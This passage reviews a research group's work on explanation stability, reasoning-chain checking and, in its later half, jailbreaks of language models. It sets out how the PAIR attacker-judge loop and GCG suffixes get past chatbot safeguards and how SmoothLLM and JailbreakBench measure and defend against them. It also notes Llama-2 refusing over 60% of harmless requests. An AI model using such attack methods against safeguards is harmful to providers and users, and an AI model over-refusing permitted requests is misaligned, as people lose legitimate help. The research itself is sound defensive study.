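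Like Wong's early certificates for image classifiers, this certificate covers every case in a set. It has no sampling error, because Xue and colleagues coordinated which parts of the image were hidden so that 64 fixed patterns give the exact average. But it applies to the smoothed classifier instead of the original, and smoothing reduced accuracy, especially for ResNet-50. The guaranteed range is probably also much smaller than the true one. When the researchers searched for failures on 250 images, predictions often stayed the same even after they added up to half the image, although a search can miss failures.

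Jin and colleagues replaced "never changes" with "rarely changes". Their *soft stability* is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a randomly chosen set of up to r hidden features is revealed. Anyone who can run the model can estimate it by drawing N such sets and counting how often the prediction holds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more to 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting that chance to at most δ and solving for N gives the same sample size as for a single step of ARES:

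N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of 0.1 at 90% confidence means ε and δ are both 0.1, so N is log(20)/0.02, or 150 samples. If the prediction holds in 135 of the 150, hospital B can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 80%. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the model or the image, and the model doesn't have to be smoothed.

With images divided into 196 patches, the method gave informative results even when it revealed up to 100 additional patches, far more than the hard guarantee could cover. On the image models, explanations from LIME and SHAP, another popular attribution tool, were more stable than those from gradient-based methods, and all of them were more stable than random selections. On RoBERTa, a language model, the methods showed no clear difference in stability. Mild smoothing, which left at least half the features visible on average, often made predictions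 more stable with little loss of accuracy.

Jin and colleagues' guarantees differ in kind from those that smoothing provides, although they describe theirs as stronger. Suppose an explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, and the letter in the corner is among the 147 hidden ones. Suppose also that revealing the letter always changes the label and revealing anything else never does. A random set of up to ten more patches would include the letter only about 7% of the time, so the explanation would have a stability rate of about 93% even though it misses the classifier's most important fault.

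They also offer a sampling test for hard stability. It needs only 22 samples at the same settings, and an explanation passes if the prediction holds in all of them. But passing shows only that changes in the prediction are probably rare. In the example with the letter, an explanation would pass about one time in five.

### Faithful to the model, useful to an expert

A stable explanation can still be a bad one, since selecting the whole image is stable but explains nothing. Both definitions also compare predictions on partly hidden images with each other, not with the prediction on the full image. If a classifier answers "pneumonia" on a full X-ray but "healthy" when most of it is blacked out, the explanation still counts as stable as long as the answer stays "healthy" when patches return. Xue and colleagues treat agreement with the original answer as a separate property, called consistency.

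Even with this kind of stability, an attribution tool may give different explanations when run twice on the same example. LIME and SHAP use random sampling, so their rankings of features can differ from run to run. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each tool 50 times per example and measured how far down the ranking the order remained reliable. With a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, SHAP's order was reliable at least as far down as LIME's for 74% to 100% of the examples, depending on the dataset. A hospital would want to know this too, because a doctor who reran the tool might see a different explanation.

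To make explanations faithful, the Penn group built them into the model. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a limitation of explanations that score each feature separately. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if two signs of disease are both present, and 0 otherwise. Either sign alone has no effect, so each should score 0, but the two scores should also add up to 1, which is impossible. Giving the pair a single score solves the problem, and the researchers proved that suitable groups can represent much more complicated combinations without error.

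Their Sum-of-Parts method converts an existing network into a model that works with groups:

1. A trained component selects up to 20 groups of features, each containing 20% of the image. Groups may overlap.
2. The original network, left unchanged, makes a prediction from each group separately.
3. A second trained component gives each group a weight, often zero, and the final prediction is the weighted sum.

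The weights faithfully explain the model's answer because the model calculates its answer from them. They show how much each group counted, but not why the original network made its prediction from that group. They also explain only the converted model, which is less accurate than the original network. Its error rate on ImageNet photographs was 26.7%, up from 9.7%. The best of the 14 alternatives that You and colleagues tested had an error rate of 30.6%.

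Wong's group worked with cosmologists on maps of how matter is distributed across the universe. A network had learned from simulated maps to estimate two quantities: Ω_m, the average density of matter, and σ₈, which describes how unevenly matter is spread. The cosmologists wanted to know which structures the network used. Sum-of-Parts gave voids, which are large regions with little matter, an average weight of 50.7% when estimating Ω_m and 41.5% for σ₈. Dense clusters received 34.0% and 28.5%. The importance of voids agrees with an earlier study that used a different explanation method, which makes the result more credible but less novel. Because the result describes how a network uses simulated maps, cosmologists would need other evidence to draw conclusions about the real universe.

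The cosmologists could use these groups because they matched structures the cosmologists already recognized. An explanation made of arbitrary patches might be just as faithful but mean nothing to them. Helen Jin, Shreya Havaldar and colleagues built *The FIX Benchmark* (2024) to measure how well a method can automatically extract the kinds of features that experts use in cosmology, psychology and medicine. The researchers acknowledged that their list of expert features is incomplete and that experts may disagree about what belongs on it. They left it to future work to study how accurate a model would be if it used only features that experts recognize.

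A good match between an explanation and expert features is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia classifier would highlight the letter in the corner of the image, which no radiologist would call a sign of disease.

### Judging a chain of reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is also a kind of explanation. The group's checker, ARES, judges each step using only the given facts and the earlier steps it has found likely to be sound. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model starts from x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. The model should get 5x = 9x − 21 but writes 5x = 9x − 20, then correctly derives x = 5 from the wrong equation.

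Suppose the entailment model gives the wrong equation a probability of 0.1. The equation then appears in about 10% of the samples. If x = 5 follows whenever the equation is present and never otherwise, the score for x = 5 is also about 0.1. ARES uses samples because an exact score would require averaging over every combination of earlier statements, and the number of combinations doubles with each statement.

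The guarantee limits the sampling error for all m steps of a chain at once if N, the number of samples per step, is at least log(2m/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence, ten steps need 265 samples each, and a thousand need 496. In practice ARES makes fewer calls to the entailment model than this, because it reuses the answer when the same premises come up again. The guarantee assumes that the given facts are as reliable as the user says and that someone has already divided the reasoning into separate claims.

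Weiqiu You and colleagues tested ARES with GPT-4o-mini and with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The table shows F1 scores, which combine recall (how many of the steps of a given kind a checker finds) with precision (how often its verdicts are right). A perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | Best rival | ARES, Qwen3-4B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.675 |
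| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.498 | 0.579 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.723 | 0.521 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.601 |

ARES did best on ClaimTrees, a set of synthetic logic problems. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored at least 0.89 on chains of 50 steps, while its rivals fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. PRMBench and DeltaBench contain more natural reasoning, and there its advantage disappeared or was within the margin of error. On PRMBench, a language model that judged the whole chain matched it. That judge scored only 0.381 on DeltaBench, where the closest rival was a method that checked each step against all the earlier ones, whether or not they were sound. Weiqiu You and colleagues think this simpler check did well because errors spread less in natural reasoning and annotators did not always mark the steps that those errors affected.

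In another test on PRMBench, each method had to pick the correct chain from a pair. Using only the final step's score, ARES chose correctly 66% of the time, and no rival exceeded 31%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the rivals probably gave many pairs the same score, which would make the gap look larger than it is. When the methods averaged the scores of all the steps, the simpler check was right 79% of the time and ARES 73%.

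With Qwen3-4B, ARES outperformed the other methods only on ClaimTrees. Weiqiu You and colleagues found that this model often accepted the next reasoning step whether or not it followed from the earlier ones.

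## What has the group's work on jailbreaks shown?

In his work on jailbreaks, Wong returned to attacks and defenses, which he had studied at Carnegie Mellon. In October 2023, he and his colleagues at Penn released an automated attack called PAIR and a defense called SmoothLLM, and in 2024 they joined researchers elsewhere to build a benchmark, JailbreakBench. Hamed Hassani and George Pappas co-wrote all three papers with Wong. Patrick Chao is first author on the PAIR and JailbreakBench papers, which Edgar Dobriban also co-wrote, and Alexander Robey is first author on the SmoothLLM paper. All three projects are chapters of Robey's Penn dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which Hassani and Pappas supervised.

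The experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores can't be used to predict how current chatbots would perform. The problems the researchers had in measuring attacks and defenses still exist.

### One model attacks another

When PAIR appeared, the best-known automated attack was GCG, by Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. GCG adds a string of odd characters to a forbidden request. It needs access to the target model's weights and makes about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, writes ordinary sentences and needs only to send prompts and read the replies. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, set it up as a loop:

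1. An attacker model receives a description of the forbidden content and writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers the prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt.

The researchers tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests, which they call behaviors. For each request, they ran 30 separate conversations of at most three rounds, or up to 90 queries. They used Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the attacker.

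| Target | Success rate | Queries per success | Same, counting failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | none | none |

The paper's query counts are averages over successful requests only, so the last column adds 90 queries for every failure. On Claude 1, PAIR succeeded on three requests, averaging 13.7 queries each, but used 8,730 queries on the 97 where it failed. Even so, PAIR needed far fewer resources than GCG on models that it could break. An average run against Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents, while GCG needed almost two hours on a data-center graphics processor.

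Some of PAIR's prompts also worked on models other than the one it had attacked. Of the prompts that succeeded on GPT-4, 65% worked on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but only 2% on Llama-2 and none on Claude 2. Chao and colleagues suggest that readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because their training data is similar.

PAIR's refinement of its attacks seems to matter less than the number of new conversations it starts. Most successes came in the first or second round of a conversation, and in very long conversations the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Later work also suggests that refinement adds little. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a collection of jailbreaks first generated with a method modeled on PAIR. The researchers dropped the method because it was not significantly better than asking a model for a single attempt. In *LJ-Bench*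 (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, an attack with no iteration was almost as effective as PAIR against every Gemini model tested.

### How the judge changes the score

PAIR used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge whether responses were jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues compared its judgments with those of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks that the human majority had identified and wrongly flagged 7% of the other responses, while GPT-4 missed 7% and wrongly flagged 16%. The researchers chose Llama Guard because they considered false alarms the worse error, and because it is an open model that anyone can rerun.

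PAIR's true success rates weren't necessarily nearly twice as high, because the judge also controls the search. When it misses a jailbreak, PAIR keeps going and may find another that the judge accepts, while a false alarm ends the search and is recorded as a success. If each of 90 attempts had an independent 7% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of runs without a real jailbreak would still be recorded as successes. The rate on plain refusals must have been far lower than 7%, since PAIR recorded no successes on Claude 2. But a judge that looks accurate on single responses can still do badly over many attempts.

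*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) scored PAIR with a different judge, Llama-3-70B. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 69% on Vicuna and from 48% to 34% on GPT-4, but rose from 51% to 71% on GPT-3.5. The change of judge may not explain all of these differences, because results also vary between runs. The PAIR paper reports both 88% and 93% for what appears to be the same attacker and target.

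On 300 examples, JailbreakBench's new official judge agreed with the human majority 90.7% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple judge that looked for set phrases. It missed 5.5% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard missed 60.9%. JailbreakBench bars submitted attacks and defenses from using the official judge, which makes it harder to tune a method to the judge's mistakes.

### A majority vote over altered copies

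Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a defense on a weakness of GCG. Its strings of odd characters are fragile, and randomly replacing a tenth of the characters in them cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna and Llama-2 to below 1%. A defender doesn't know which part of a prompt is the attack, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
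2. Run the model on every copy, and have a judge classify each response.
3. Return one of the responses from the majority side.

The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2025, includes a certificate. It assumes that an attack string works until at least k of its characters change and always fails after that. Under this assumption, the probability that the defense succeeds is

Σ_{t=⌈N/2⌉}^{N} C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^{N−t}

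where α is the chance that a single altered copy resists the attack, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The value of α depends on k, q and the lengths of the prompt and the string. In the Llama-2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If two changes are enough to break the attack, almost every copy will resist.

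Majority voting across copies of a prompt helps only if each copy is more likely than not to resist the jailbreak. Suppose hospital B's chatbot runs nine copies of each prompt. If each copy resists with probability 0.8, a majority resists 98% of the time. If each resists with probability 0.4, a majority resists only 27% of the time, which is worse than running a single copy. With 21 copies, that figure drops to 17%.

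Fluent jailbreaks are harder for SmoothLLM to stop because their effect depends on their meaning. A model can usually interpret a sentence with a few wrong letters, so the altered copies may be nearly as harmful as the original. In the PAIR paper's tests on Vicuna, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 56% to 5%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 39%. PAIR's rate fell from 48% to 25% on GPT-4, but from 51% to 10% on GPT-3.5. All of these tests reused prompts that PAIR or GCG had prepared against an undefended model, so they may understate what an attacker could achieve by preparing prompts against SmoothLLM itself. Robey and colleagues tested a version of GCG that did this and found it no more effective.

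The certificate is also weaker than Wong's earlier ones for image classifiers, because it covers only attacks that fit the assumption, and a defender cannot know k for an attack nobody has seen yet.

SmoothLLM requires no retraining, but it multiplies the computation needed to answer each message by N, the number of copies it runs. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs vastly more queries than the defense, which typically uses 20 or fewer. That comparison favors the defense, because an attacker only has to generate a string once, while a chatbot provider has to process extra copies of every message, including harmless ones. With only two copies, SmoothLLM still cut GCG's success rate from 98% to about 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to about 3% on Llama-2.

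Changing characters can also make answers to ordinary questions less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. When more characters were changed, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges counted that reply as a jailbreak.

### Rewording instead of random characters

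*SmoothLLM* had suggested replacing random character changes with changes that preserve meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) did this. The project was led from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Robey, Pappas, Hassani and Wong were coauthors. The defense has the model reword each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways, such as correcting the spelling, translating or summarizing, and then takes a vote as before. Correcting the spelling destroys much of a GCG string. Summarizing works better against PAIR, because a summary may drop the misleading context around a request.

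No single rewording suited every prompt. Summarizing every prompt reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 28%, but it also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 46.8% to 29.1%. The researchers therefore trained a small network to choose a rewording for each prompt. With this method, PAIR's success rate was 20% and the instruction-following score was 44.2%. With versions of SmoothLLM, PAIR's success rate was 46% to 56% and the instruction-following score was between 18.7% and 29.2%. The new method lowered Llama-2's instruction-following score more than Vicuna's, from 44.7% to 31.1%.

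These results may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the network that chose the rewordings had trained on other prompts from GCG, PAIR and the instruction-following test. AutoDAN, an attack the network had not trained on, succeeded 26% of the time on Vicuna. When Ji and colleagues ran the attacks directly against the defended model instead of reusing old prompts, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without a defense. The method also takes more computation per copy than SmoothLLM, since the model has to rewrite each copy before answering it.

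The rewordings also helped in studying GCG. When Vicuna paraphrased a prompt containing one of GCG's strings, the string often became a readable instruction. People who saw two such paraphrases and one response matched the response to the correct paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At least some of the strings that look like nonsense therefore seem to carry meaning for the model.

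### A common set of tests

By 2024, results on jailbreaks were hard to compare. PAIR's success rate on an undefended Llama-2 was 4% in the original paper, but 16% in one of the semantic smoothing experiments and 86% in another. The experiments used different requests, judges and procedures. JailbreakBench was an attempt to make such numbers comparable. Its team came from Penn, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, and included Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who had earlier rejected Wong's explanation of catastrophic overfitting.

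JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories, based on OpenAI's usage policies. Just over half are new, and the rest come from earlier collections. Each behavior has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful request is about setting up a fake charity, and its counterpart is about businesses that misused donations in the past. Testing models on the counterparts shows which ones avoid jailbreaks by refusing too much. Llama-2, against which PAIR had a 0% success rate, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%.

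Anyone who submits an attack to the benchmark must state its threat model, meaning whether the attacker could see the target's weights, could only send prompts, or prepared the prompts on another model. The benchmark also fixes the judge, the system prompts and the response length, and publishes the results on a leaderboard. Each of the three defenses in the main results let some attacks through on at least one model.

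Chao and colleagues also store the successful prompts and the responses, so that others can check a result or train models to resist the attacks. They argue that this adds little risk, because most attack code is already public and search engines can find most of the information. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, instead withhold their attack prompts from the public, to limit misuse and to stop developers from fitting models to the test, but let approved auditors examine the evidence. Open prompts make results easier to check, but a high score is less convincing once developers have had time to train on the prompts.

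### Why models drop rules

*Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation of why jailbreaks work, which these scores do not provide. It treats instructions in a prompt as if-then rules. Hospital B might tell its chatbot, "If someone asks for a patient's record, refuse." The model can go wrong by losing track of a fact, failing to apply a rule, or concluding something that no rule supports. The researchers proved that a very small transformer, with one layer, can follow such rules correctly, but that a malicious prompt can still make it fail in each of these ways. In language models, a mechanism called attention determines how much each part of a prompt influences the next word. The theory predicts that a model may drop a rule when its attention to that rule falls. In experiments with GPT-2, Llama-2 and Llama-3, attention to the broken rule did fall during successful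 attacks. However, the Llama tests used only 15 handwritten examples, and the researchers describe the link between their theory and large models as "only correlational". The theory also covers only rules given in the prompt, and chatbots learn many of their refusals during training, so it may not explain how PAIR gets past those refusals.

### Use by AI companies and newer tests

Wong reports in his CV that Meta used PAIR in developing Llama 3, that Anthropic used it to test Claude models in its "Sleeper Agents" research, and that Google used JailbreakBench to test Gemini 1.5. The JailbreakBench paper also lists the Gemini 1.5 team as a user of its behaviors. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later Google report, describes automated testing in which some Gemini models act as attackers and others as judges. This resembles PAIR, but the report cites other research when it introduces the method, so the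 resemblance alone is not evidence that Google took the idea from Penn.

Newer benchmarks still use models as judges and still face the difficulties of doing so. *LJ-Bench* compared four language models as judges of Gemini's responses and found similar patterns in their scores. This makes the results less dependent on one judge, but it is weaker evidence than agreement with people because models can make the same mistakes. Maple and colleagues compared their judges with human raters and found that the judges too often labeled safe responses unsafe. In the PAIR experiments, Llama Guard had mostly made the opposite mistake, labeling unsafe responses safe.

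The MLCommons benchmark tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, first unaltered and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase averaged about 21 points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer. If every model counts equally, the average increase for the five larger models must have been roughly zero. These percentages are not comparable with PAIR's, because they average over individual prompts, whereas PAIR counts a request as broken if any of up to 90 attempts succeeds. The benchmark also leaves out models that use tools and attacks that span several messages.

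Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts. They may also have refused because a prompt looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. In that case, a hospital's chatbot might refuse a harmless question worded like a jailbreak.
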